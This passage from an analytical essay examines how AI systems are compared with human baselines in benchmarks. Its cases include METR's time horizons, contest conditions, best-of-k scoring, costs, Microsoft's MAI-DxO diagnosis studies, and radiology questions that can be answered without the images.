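METR's human times exclude failed attempts. On the two sets of longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues recorded 558 human attempts, of which 286 succeeded. If two people solve a problem in two and three hours and two others give up after six hours each, METR records a human time of about 2.4 hours. This leaves out the 12 hours of unsuccessful work, which are evidence that a typical professional would need longer.

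Leaving out failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, which makes the AI system's horizon look shorter too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the failed attempts included, and they rose by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks about equally shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the error would grow with task length, and the doubling time would be wrong as well.

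About half of the human attempts at these longer tasks failed, so a model that meets the 50% threshold by succeeding half the time isn't necessarily less reliable than the professionals who supplied the times.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. METR says its times are probably too long as a guide to everyday work, because its contractors lack the background knowledge that a regular employee has. In one small comparison by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, which is a much bigger effect than the omission of failed attempts.

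### Task size in a company's own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also measures tasks by how long they would take a person. It reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of assigned internal research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, up from 23% in March. That range describes the size of the task, not how long the agents ran or how long a researcher waited for the answer.

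Agents' success rates also vary widely around the average, and two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

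A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, if success falls with task length roughly as it does on METR's curve. METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is about a work week. The gap is wider at 80% success, where Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI.

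Naam's ratio is uncertain because its METR figure is an extrapolation from scores on a different index. Some of the tasks that OpenAI's staff gave to agents may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. The direction of the gap is still believable, because METR's tasks are self-contained and can be checked automatically, and OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on the tasks employees assign them. Both organisations measure tasks in human hours, but that doesn't make an hour of one kind of work equivalent to an hour of the other.

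OpenAI has also reported that its research organisation ran 3.1 "agent workdays" for every human workday, which sounds similar but measures something else. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, explains that the company added up the agents' running time and divided it into eight-hour days. An agent that finishes a full day's human work in one hour therefore adds one eighth of a workday, while an agent that runs for eight hours and fails adds a whole one. The figure shows how heavily OpenAI uses its agents, but three agent workdays could contain much more or much less than three days of human work.

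### Contest conditions

Programming contests have strict rules for people, but evaluators often test AI systems under different ones. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (Alarifi and Alam, 2026) tests OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. It compares the model's scores with the official results but describes how much the conditions differed.

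| | IOI contestants | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 hours for three problems | one response per problem |
| Submissions per problem | up to 50 | 1 |
| Feedback | results after each submission | none |
| Score | best result on each part of the problem, added up | result of the single submission |

GPT-5.5 averaged 67 points out of 100 on the 2022 problem, where the average contestant scored about 38. On the problems from 2024 and 2025 it averaged 31 and 25, below the average contestant and less than half of what gold medallists scored.

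Everything in the table except the unstated computing cost favours the students, so these conditions can't explain the AI's lead on the 2022 problem. The model may have remembered published solutions. Solutions to all three problems were public before its training data ended, and those to the 2022 problem, the oldest, had been online longest. The AI's two defeats are harder to interpret, because GPT-5.5 might have done better with 50 submissions and feedback on each, or with more reasoning effort than the medium setting Alarifi and Alam used.

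Some AI systems have competed under the same limits as the human contestants. OpenAI said that its system at the 2025 IOI had the same five hours and 50 submissions as the students, and no internet access. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, OpenAI's system also had the same five hours as the teams. It solved all 12 problems, 11 of them with its first submission and the hardest with its ninth.

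Such rules equalize clock time and official submissions but not the work behind each submission. A seven-hour limit, like the one for the 2026 AtCoder finalists, restricts a person to seven hours of thought. In the same seven hours, a company can run a team of agents like Google DeepMind's, or as many copies of a model as it can pay for. Programs that the agents try and discard in private don't count as submissions. Neither do a student's discarded drafts, but the student has time for far fewer of them.

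### Best-of-*k* scoring

*Best-of-k* scoring gives a performer *k* tries and counts the best one. If each try has a chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A system with a 30% chance of success per try has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing all five tries, so it succeeds at least once about 83% of the time. If the rule required success on all five tries, the same system would score 0.2%. An evaluator could truthfully publish 30%, 83% or 0.2%, and a reader who doesn't know the rule can't tell which kind of figure it is.

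The formula for independent tries usually overstates a real system's chance of succeeding at least once in several tries, because its tries aren't independent. When METR ran GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it has a 50% chance per try on each mixed task. Its overall success rate with one try is then 50%. The formula predicts 97% for five tries, but the true figure is about 66%, because more tries don't help with the tasks it always fails.

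METR averages over its runs instead of counting only the best, so its time horizons describe a single attempt. If the invented agent with a two-hour horizon were scored on the best of five independent attempts, its horizon would rise to about 18 hours. The increase would be smaller if the attempts tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but even a much smaller increase could look like a year of progress.

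Best-of-*k* scoring makes sense when there is a reliable way to pick out the good answer, such as hidden tests in a programming contest or a proof checker in mathematics. A patient given five diagnoses, one of them right, can't use them unless someone knows which one is right. When no one can tell, the evaluator should let the system choose its final answer and score only that one.

People also benefit from repeated tries. An IOI contestant's score combines the best results from up to 50 submissions, so comparing it with a single AI response puts the AI at a disadvantage.

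Evaluators can also pick the best result without announcing a rule for doing so. Alarifi and Alam worded each problem in nine ways and ran each wording nine times. On the 2022 problem, gold medallists averaged about 77 points. GPT-5.5 averaged 67 across all the wordings but 79 with the best one, which told the model that it was competing against other solvers. A paper that reported only that wording could have claimed a result above gold-medal level. If evaluators choose a wording after seeing the scores, some of its advantage is probably luck, and they would need to test it on new problems to find out how much.

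### Cost per task

Cost is a common unit for comparing people, computers and repeated attempts. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and someone can keep trying until one works, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. At $4 an attempt and a 30% success rate, that is about $13, compared with $200 for a person who needs two hours at $100 an hour.

The $13 figure excludes the cost of checking whether each attempt worked. If a programmer spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, every attempt costs $29 and the average success costs about $97. If the check takes 45 minutes, the average success costs about $263, and it is cheaper to have the person do the job. The AI system is equally capable in both cases, but each failure takes more of the programmer's time in the second, and a test with automatic scoring does not measure that time.

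Cost is an imperfect unit because computing prices change quickly, wages differ between countries, and a laboratory pays less to run its own model than it charges customers. OpenAI therefore specifies list prices when it reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day. Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day for one researcher. At that level the computing can easily cost more than the researcher, and a claim that agents save money would have to include the cost of failed runs.

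## Tools, reference works and colleagues

A doctor who looks up a rare disease and a model that runs code to check its arithmetic are both using tools. *Tool access* covers everything a performer may use beyond its own memory and reasoning. For people, these can include search engines, textbooks, calculators, code execution, colleagues and AI assistants. A model can use most of these too, but only through its scaffold.

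Banning search in a test puts doctors at a greater disadvantage than a model trained on medical textbooks, even when the ban applies to both. The model can still draw on much of the textbooks' content, while doctors forget details of what they have read and expect to look them up.

Microsoft's diagnosis study shows how much access to reference works matters, because the company published results for doctors without them in 2025 and for doctors with them in 2026.

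### Microsoft's 2025 study

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the interactive exercise based on 304 consecutive New England Journal of Medicine cases. The doctor or AI system began with two or three sentences about a patient and had one chance to give a final diagnosis.

A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, stood in for the patient. It had the full case file, including the diagnosis, but released a finding only when someone asked for it, and it refused vague requests. If someone ordered a test that the published case didn't mention, it invented a plausible result. In early trials it had answered "Not Available" instead, from which participants could tell that they were on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the model's responses, flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none had given away the diagnosis.

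Another OpenAI model, o3, scored the final diagnoses from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counted as correct, meaning the core disease was right and the patient's care would be largely the same. Microsoft's best-scoring system also ran on o3, so the same model helped produce that system's diagnoses and scored them. Physicians checked 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors', and disagreed with o3 on whether the diagnosis was correct in only five of the 112. In four of those five, they thought o3's score was too low.

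Automated judges don't always agree this well. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), a similar test based on real emergency visits for chest pain, used the same cut-off of 4 out of 5. Its three graders put accuracy at 58.5%, 54.8% and 46.0%. A 12.5-point difference could easily change the ranking of two similar AI systems, but it is far smaller than the lead over doctors that Microsoft reported.

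The doctors were 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They typed into a chat window, worked through an average of 36 cases each and spent 11.8 minutes per case. Nori and colleagues set no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry. The doctors got 19.9% right, and the best got 41%.

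Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, is a scaffold in which one model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another chooses tests to distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The most accurate version, which scored 85.5%, ran several panels on each case and had a further panel choose among their answers.

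That score covers all 304 cases, but the doctors saw only the 56 most recent. This mismatch can't explain the lead, because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set. Most of the 56 also appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the answers to those cases.

### Why Microsoft barred outside sources

Nori and colleagues barred outside sources partly because the published cases are online, so a doctor who searched for the symptoms might have found the answer. They also wanted to measure what the doctors could do without help from AI, and search engines show summaries written by AI.

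These are good reasons to ban web search but weaker reasons to ban textbooks, which describe diseases in general and rarely contain the answer to a particular case. The researchers could have given the doctors an offline reference work without either risk.

The AI system couldn't search either, and it got its information from the simulated patient, as the doctors did. The ban therefore weakens a claim about capability less than a claim about replacing doctors.

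Carvalho and colleagues also objected that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions. The sample is too small to establish how well generalists do on average, but the 21 doctors made 764 diagnoses between them, and even the best doctor's score was less than half of the AI's. The chance selection of weak doctors is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

### The 2026 study, with references allowed

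In October 2026 *Science* published a new version of the study, which Microsoft announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). MAI-DxO now ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of the same 304 cases. Doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources.

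| | Doctors without references | Doctors with references |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' score | 22% | 36% |
| AI's lead | 61 points | 47 points |
| AI's correct answers | 3.8 times as many | 2.3 times as many |
| AI's errors | about a fifth as many | about a quarter as many |

References raised the doctors' score by 14 points and cut the AI's lead by almost a quarter, but the AI still scored higher. They also explain why Microsoft's claim went from "more than four times" to "more than twice" sixteen months later. The AI's score hardly changed between the two versions, so nearly all of the drop came from the doctors' higher score.

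If some doctors found the published cases online, 36% overstates how well they could diagnose a new patient with the same references. The AI's true lead would then be larger than 47 points.

### The missing colleagues

Neither version let the doctors consult each other. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) points out that specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult, and the study included neither. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether a system with such broad knowledge should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team.

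The formula for repeated attempts gives a rough idea of what a team of generalists could do. Suppose four doctors with references work on a case separately, each with a 36% chance of success. If their successes are independent, at least one will be right 83% of the time (1 − 0.64⁴), which equals MAI-DxO's score. To reach that score, the team would also have to recognize the right answer every time. Real doctors tend to fail on the same hard cases, so four generalists working this way would probably still score lower than the AI.

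The calculation leaves out the benefit of discussion, which can produce a diagnosis that none of the doctors had thought of alone. It also leaves out specialists, who would each start with a higher chance of success on cases in their own field. The study supports the claim that MAI-DxO outperforms a generalist who uses reference works but consults no colleagues, but it does not show whether the system would outperform a hospital.

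### Hard cases and emergency cases

The journal picks difficult and instructive cases. None of the patients turn out to be healthy or to have a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who didn't have one.

The *Science* version added a second set of cases, from 325 emergency patients, that were more typical of ordinary practice. MAI-DxO scored 80% on them and doctors scored 47%. This 33-point lead is smaller than its lead on the journal's cases but still large, so the AI's advantage doesn't depend entirely on rare diseases.

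These were simulations too. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

### Is the AI cheaper than doctors?

Microsoft also said that its system saves money. In 2025, King and Nori wrote that MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis "more cost-effectively than physicians". The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the AI's diagnostic work-ups cost less than those of human doctors.

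The cost is the estimated price of the tests ordered, plus $300 for each visit. MAI-DxO's several settings differ much more in cost than in accuracy. The 2025 figures below come from Nori and colleagues, and the 2026 figures come from DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Science* version. The last column is the cost per case divided by the share of correct diagnoses.

| Year | Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
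|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Doctors without references | 19.9% | $2,963 | $14,900 |
| 2025 | o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | $10,000 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | $3,000 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | $5,800 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 | $8,400 |
| 2026 | Doctors with references | about 36% | $4,725 | $13,100 |
| 2026 | GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 | $10,700 |
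| 2026 | MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 | $2,800 |
| 2026 | MAI-DxO, main result | 83.2% | $5,430 | $6,500 |

In both years, the version behind the headline accuracy cost more than the doctors. The 2025 version, which scored 85.5%, cost more than twice as much per case as the doctors did. The 2026 version, which scored 83.2%, cost 15% more than doctors with references.

Microsoft's claim still holds for the versions with a budget, which estimate the cost of each test and can cancel the test. In 2026 such a version was more than twice as accurate as the doctors at less than half the cost. An accurate headline could have combined a high score with a low cost, as long as both numbers came from the same version. The abstract of the 2025 paper reports both numbers for one version, with 80% accuracy and a saving of 20%.

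Whether the AI costs less than doctors also depends on the unit. The most accurate versions cost more than doctors per case, but every version in the table costs less per correct diagnosis, even o3 and GPT-5 without the scaffold. King and Nori's wording fits the comparison per correct diagnosis. But that measure leaves out any harm from a wrong answer beyond wasted tests. It also counts the doctor's guess as the end of the case, when a generalist would usually refer a puzzling patient to a specialist, whose tests would add to the bill.

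All of these costs are estimates based mainly on one American health system's 2023 prices, and a different pricing rule would change them. *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, for example, charges a flat $45 for each blood draw, however many results the doctor wants from it, and nothing for questions or an examination. *GraphDx* (2026) introduces a competing AI system that also makes MAI-DxO look less economical. It reports average costs of $1,497 for MAI-DxO and $340 for its own system on a set of hospital cases, with both running on the model DeepSeek-V3.

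### What the scaffold adds

A scaffold can improve a model's score much as reference works improve a doctor's. DoNews describes a patient who had been falling for months, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve problems and gave a vague explanation involving several causes. With the MAI-DxO scaffold, the same model connected the patient's bleeding gums to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

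How much the scaffold helps depends on the model inside it. On the journal's cases, Begeek reports these scores:

| Model | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 72% | almost 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |

GPT-5 scores about seven points higher than the newer GPT-5.5 without the scaffold but about four points lower with it, so which model looks better at diagnosis depends on whether the evaluator uses the scaffold.

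Both models outperform the doctors with or without the scaffold, so the scaffold doesn't explain their lead. It also made almost no difference on the emergency cases. Microsoft's result is due more to the models it bought from OpenAI than to the panel of virtual doctors it built around them.

The scaffold doesn't help every model. Nori and colleagues found that it improved the models they tested by 11 percentage points on average, though they limited this conclusion to "sufficiently capable" models. *GraphDx* found that MAI-DxO improved accuracy with DeepSeek-V3 but that performance collapsed with the smaller Llama-3.3. *GraphDx* describes a competing system, so its developers have a reason to look for such failures, but the finding is consistent with Microsoft's qualification.

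This scaffold has no obvious human equivalent. Because one model plays all five roles, MAI-DxO resembles a doctor working through a checklist, who lists three possible diagnoses, looks for evidence against the favourite and asks whether a cheaper test would do. The doctors in the study could have followed such a checklist, and giving them one would show how much of the benefit comes from the procedure. The version with several panels is more like a group of doctors who work separately and let a colleague choose among their answers.

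### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

The setup also makes a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of game-like puzzles in which players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle environment, and the leading AI models scored under 1%.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both results from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Only the first score supports a claim that the model has caught up with people on the test.

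The choice of setup also affects comparisons between models. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. That puts it ahead of Astra on that setup. Astra's 100% can't show that it is the better player, because Fable's 79% came from a setup that nobody had adapted to it.

A standard setup gives every model the same scaffold, so differences in score should come from the models. It can still suit one developer's models better than another's, just as the same chat window can suit a chatbot better than a doctor. A setup adapted to each model gets closer to the best that model can do, but part of the score may be due to the work of the people who adapted it.

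Whether a comparison with people is fair depends on what the adaptation supplies. Software that keeps a model's notes from one move to the next gives the model what human players already have, a memory of what they just tried. If the software contained hints about how the puzzles work, it would give the model part of the answer, and human players would need the same hints for a fair test.

### Should people be tested with AI tools?

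By 2026, many programmers and some doctors use AI for much of their work, so a human baseline without AI may describe a way of working that few people still follow. In a test of whether AI can replace staff, the staff's usual tools would include AI.

Access to AI doesn't always improve a baseline. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. An evaluator therefore can't estimate the AI-assisted baseline by asking people how much AI helps them.

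The trial used AI tools from early 2025, and METR soon began a larger one. In February 2026, METR reported that ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considered these estimates unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would forbid AI on half of their tasks. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. The missing people and tasks were probably those for which AI was most useful, so the true time saving was probably larger than the estimates.

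The same problem affects tests that compare an AI system with unaided people. Developers who agree to work without AI may be the ones who have kept in practice, and would then score higher than a typical developer who suddenly lost access. Or they may work on unusual problems where AI is little help. Either way, they are no longer a good sample of the profession. Evaluators can reuse human results recorded before AI tools became common, but each new, harder test needs new human attempts.

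There is still a good argument against giving the human side AI. People who can use the system under test can copy its answers, so their score partly measures the system. If the AI alone then outscores people who have it, the result shows that they made its answers worse, as in Goh and colleagues' trial. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show how good the physicians are. An AI-assisted baseline also rises whenever the model improves, even if the people stay the same, which makes it unsuitable for tracking AI progress over several years.

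I think it is worth having both an unaided baseline for claims about capability and an AI-assisted baseline for claims about replacement. People in a replacement test should keep their normal tools, even if those include the AI system itself, because the test then measures whether the employer would gain or lose by removing the person.

Access to other tools matters even when the baseline of interest is a person assisted by AI. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone, then reassessed them with a model's suggestions. They couldn't consult references until they had finished both rounds. Any improvement would therefore reflect what AI adds for a doctor without references, which is probably more than it adds for a doctor who has them. Both rounds also took place on the same day, so some of the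 improvement could come from seeing the cases a second time.

Search engines now make it hard to keep these baselines separate. A doctor who looks up a symptom online may see an AI-written summary above the medical sources, as Nori and colleagues feared. An evaluator who wants to allow references but exclude AI has to block those summaries or provide the references offline. Otherwise, some people in the "no AI" group will use AI without meaning to.

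## Which tasks are counted and what counts as success

Even when people and an AI system have the same time and tools, an evaluator has to decide which tasks to include, what information to supply with each and which answers to count as successes. Each decision can favour either side. In a test of diagnosis, rare diseases favour whoever remembers the most medical literature, while everyday complaints may favour whoever has treated the most patients. A written summary saves the AI system from examining the patient, but it can leave out a detail the system would have asked about. Scoring can reward long lists of diagnoses by giving credit for any correct entry, or short lists by deducting marks for wrong ones.

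When AI is better at some tasks and humans are better at others, the choice of tasks can decide which scores higher. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* compares language models with two physicians on an exam in prenatal diagnosis. The models did at least as well as both physicians on factual questions, but even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points lower than the chief physician on questions about patients' cases.

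Suppose an AI system leads by 10 points on factual questions and trails by 25 on cases. If cases make up a share *s* of the exam, its overall lead in points is

10(1 − *s*) − 25*s* = 10 − 35*s*

The AI scores higher overall if cases make up less than about 29% of the exam (10/35), and lower if they make up more. The examiners could therefore reverse the result by changing the share of cases, even if neither side performed any differently. When one side is better at every kind of task, the mix only changes the size of the gap. Microsoft's system, for example, led doctors on both the journal's puzzles and ordinary emergency cases, but by less on the emergency cases.

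### Three scores for the same teaching cases

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 models on published cases and on the records of real emergency patients. The published cases included 143 of the New England Journal of Medicine's clinicopathological conferences, the series Microsoft also used. For each one, a preview version of o1 wrote a *differential diagnosis*, a ranked list of the diseases a patient might have. Two physicians compared the lists with the published diagnoses.

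| What counts as success | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The correct diagnosis is first on the list | 52% |
| The correct diagnosis is anywhere on the list | 78% |
| The list has a correct, very close or potentially helpful diagnosis | 98% |

The model solves half of these cases, more than three quarters or nearly all of them, depending on the rule for success. The strictest rule suits a doctor who will treat the first disease on the list, while the most lenient might suit one who only wants a reminder of what to consider. An earlier study had recorded physicians' answers for 101 of the cases, and the model did better than those physicians both at ranking the right diagnosis first and at including it in the top ten.

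The choice of what to score mattered even more in a test on 20 virtual patients from a teaching programme. Graders gave perfect scores for explaining the reasoning to 78 of the model's 80 write-ups, 28 of 80 by senior physicians and 16 of 72 by doctors in training. They also counted how many of the diagnoses too dangerous to miss were on the first list of possible diagnoses. The model had no significant lead over either group on that measure, which presumably matters more to patients than the quality of the write-up.

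The model also took the six cases from Goh's trial and scored 97%, compared with 74% for physicians with their usual resources. With so few cases, the estimated lead of 20 points had a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 41. The abstract's statement that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments is therefore too strong.

### Emergency patients at three stages

For the other part of the study, Brodeur and colleagues used the records of 76 patients seen in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At three stages of each patient's care, the full version of o1 and two attending physicians in internal medicine each read the same records and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and a list counted as a success if it contained the true diagnosis or one very close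 to it. The scorers usually could not tell who had written a list; one answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes what the records contained at each stage.

| Stage | Main contents of the record | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
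| Triage | Nurse's notes, main complaint, vital signs | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | History, examination, scan reports, laboratory results | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | Admitting doctors' history, examination, assessment and plan | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the better physician fell from 12 points at triage to 11 at the emergency doctor's assessment and 3 at admission. Brodeur and colleagues describe the gap as widest at triage, when doctors know least about the patient, but this is true only for the better physician. The lead over the other physician was 17 points at triage, 20 at the next stage and 12 at admission. With 76 patients, a single patient accounts for the difference between a 12-point and an 11-point lead. There is firmer evidence that the lead was smallest at admission, where it was no longer statistically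 significant.

AI's lead over doctors was smaller at admission than at triage, perhaps partly because the later records included the treating doctors' views on what was wrong. Anyone reading those records could see these views, so the test measured less of the reader's own reasoning. An evaluator who used only the admission records might have reported that AI and doctors were about equal, while one who used only the triage notes would have reported a clear win for AI.

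The sample also included only patients ill enough to be admitted to the hospital, so the test didn't measure how well the model or the physicians recognize that someone can safely go home.

### Diagnosis from text alone

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that a model outperformed physicians at diagnosing real emergency patients, but the physicians worked from written records and never met the patients. Those records, like the written cases, left out what a doctor would notice at the bedside, and doctors don't normally diagnose from text alone.

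Brodeur and colleagues accept this objection. They emphasize that they tested both sides only on text, and that existing research suggests current models are weaker at reasoning about sounds and images. They add that emergency doctors mostly have to decide who needs care first, where each patient should go and what to do immediately, and that naming the disease is often less urgent. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and ask for trials with patients. The 2024 version had "superhuman" in its title, but the *Science* paper does not.

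As in Goh's trial, clinicians had already examined the patients and chosen what to write down. The comparison is still fair for the task Brodeur and colleagues set, which was to give a second opinion based on the record. A hospital that wanted the model to give the first opinion would need to know how well it performs without a clinician's notes.

### Why two studies disagree about lists of diagnoses

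Two weeks before the *Science* paper appeared, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, reported that language models were poor at differential diagnosis. They tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference. They revealed each case in steps and asked for possible diagnoses, then tests, a final diagnosis and treatment. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group whose researchers led the study, every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information, but the models often failed more than 80% of the questions about possible diagnoses.

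A list failed if it missed any correct option or included any wrong one. This rule is much stricter than Brodeur's, which required only one correct entry and did not penalize wrong ones. If a model judges each of a question's ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it is 85% accurate when scored by option but gets all ten right on only about 20% of such questions (0.85¹⁰).

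The rule probably also explains much of the gap between lists and final diagnoses. A final diagnosis usually has one right answer, so there are fewer ways to get it partly wrong. In an analysis of accuracy rather than complete success, lists scored only about 8 points lower than the question type Rao and colleagues used as a reference.

They also combined the five kinds of question into a new score. They plotted a model's accuracy on five axes, joined the points and divided the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. If the five accuracies in order around the plot are *r*₁ to *r*₅, the score is

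(*r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₂*r*₃ + *r*₃*r*₄ + *r*₄*r*₅ + *r*₅*r*₁) / 5

The score multiplies accuracies together, so a model with 90% accuracy on everything scores 0.81, and one with 80% scores 0.64. This multiplication produces most of the extra spread between models, though Rao and colleagues present the spread as a sign that their score captures differences that plain accuracy misses. The two measures rank the models almost identically (correlation 0.98). The score also depends on the order of the axes, which has no medical meaning. A model with three perfect results and two of 50% scores 0.65 if the weak results are next to each other and 0.60 if they aren't.

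No doctors took the test, so the study can't show whether they would have written better lists. Rao and colleagues say that models settle on one answer too early while clinicians keep several possibilities open. This may be true, but showing it would require testing both. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, which probably lowered some models' scores. The study is still a useful warning that a high score for final diagnoses doesn't guarantee a complete list at the start, when a missed possibility could mean that nobody orders the right test.

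### A chest X-ray test without the X-rays

A test can also supply more information than its designers intended. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 sets of chest X-rays. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the questions from radiologists' reports. On 200 randomly chosen cases, the medical model MedGemma answered 84% correctly, while three radiology residents (doctors still in specialist training) answered 66%, 70% and 77% correctly. Pal and colleagues called this a milestone at which AI exceeded expert performance.

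Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, then trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 of the practice questions with the images removed. On questions it hadn't seen before, it outscored every leading image-reading model they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The radiologists were probably the same three residents, who averaged 71%.

A model that can't receive images can't read X-rays, so the questions must have given away many of the answers. Some diseases are more common than others, so a model can learn which answer is usually right for a given kind of question. A language model that writes hundreds of thousands of questions may also phrase correct and incorrect options slightly differently. Pal and colleagues had filtered out questions that anyone could answer with a simple internet search, but the remaining questions could still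 contain such clues. Residents who were looking at the images had little reason to search for patterns in the wording, and they hadn't practised on 100,000 examples.

A high score on these questions therefore isn't good evidence of skill with X-rays, for MedGemma or any other model, though MedGemma may still have used the images and its lead over the residents may have been real. The problem extends beyond one test. Across six widely used tests with images or video, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, on average, when Asadi and colleagues left the images out.

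*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same problem by keeping each question and changing the X-ray. If a model correctly answers that a patient has fluid around the lungs, its answer should change when it is given the X-ray of a patient who doesn't. One medical model answered yes to every question, whatever the image showed. Four systems did use the image, but when the new X-ray changed the correct answer, they still repeated about half of the answers they had originally got right.

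The choice of questions can hide a model's tendency to answer yes. In one group of 452 questions, every patient had the condition being asked about, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%. A model that received no images scored 92% on that group, but only 46% on a group of 1,400 questions in which slightly more than half of the correct answers were no. Always answering no would have scored higher on the second group. How common a condition is also affects how many false alarms a screening test produces.

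Two radiologists and the AI systems also answered questions about 200 cases balanced between yes and no. The radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%, so people did better on a test that rewarded guessing less. The difference from ReXVQA could come from the questions, but Lotfinia and colleagues also used fully qualified radiologists and a different selection of models. All the models had freely downloadable weights, so the result doesn't show how the strongest commercial models would have done.

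### Passing tests and writing acceptable code

Programming benchmarks usually count a solution as a success if it passes automated tests. Before accepting a change, the people who run a software project, its *maintainers*, also expect it to follow the project's conventions, be understandable to other programmers, and not break anything the tests don't cover.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's staff then reviewed some of its work by hand and judged none of it ready to use without changes. Common problems were missing tests, poor formatting and low code quality.

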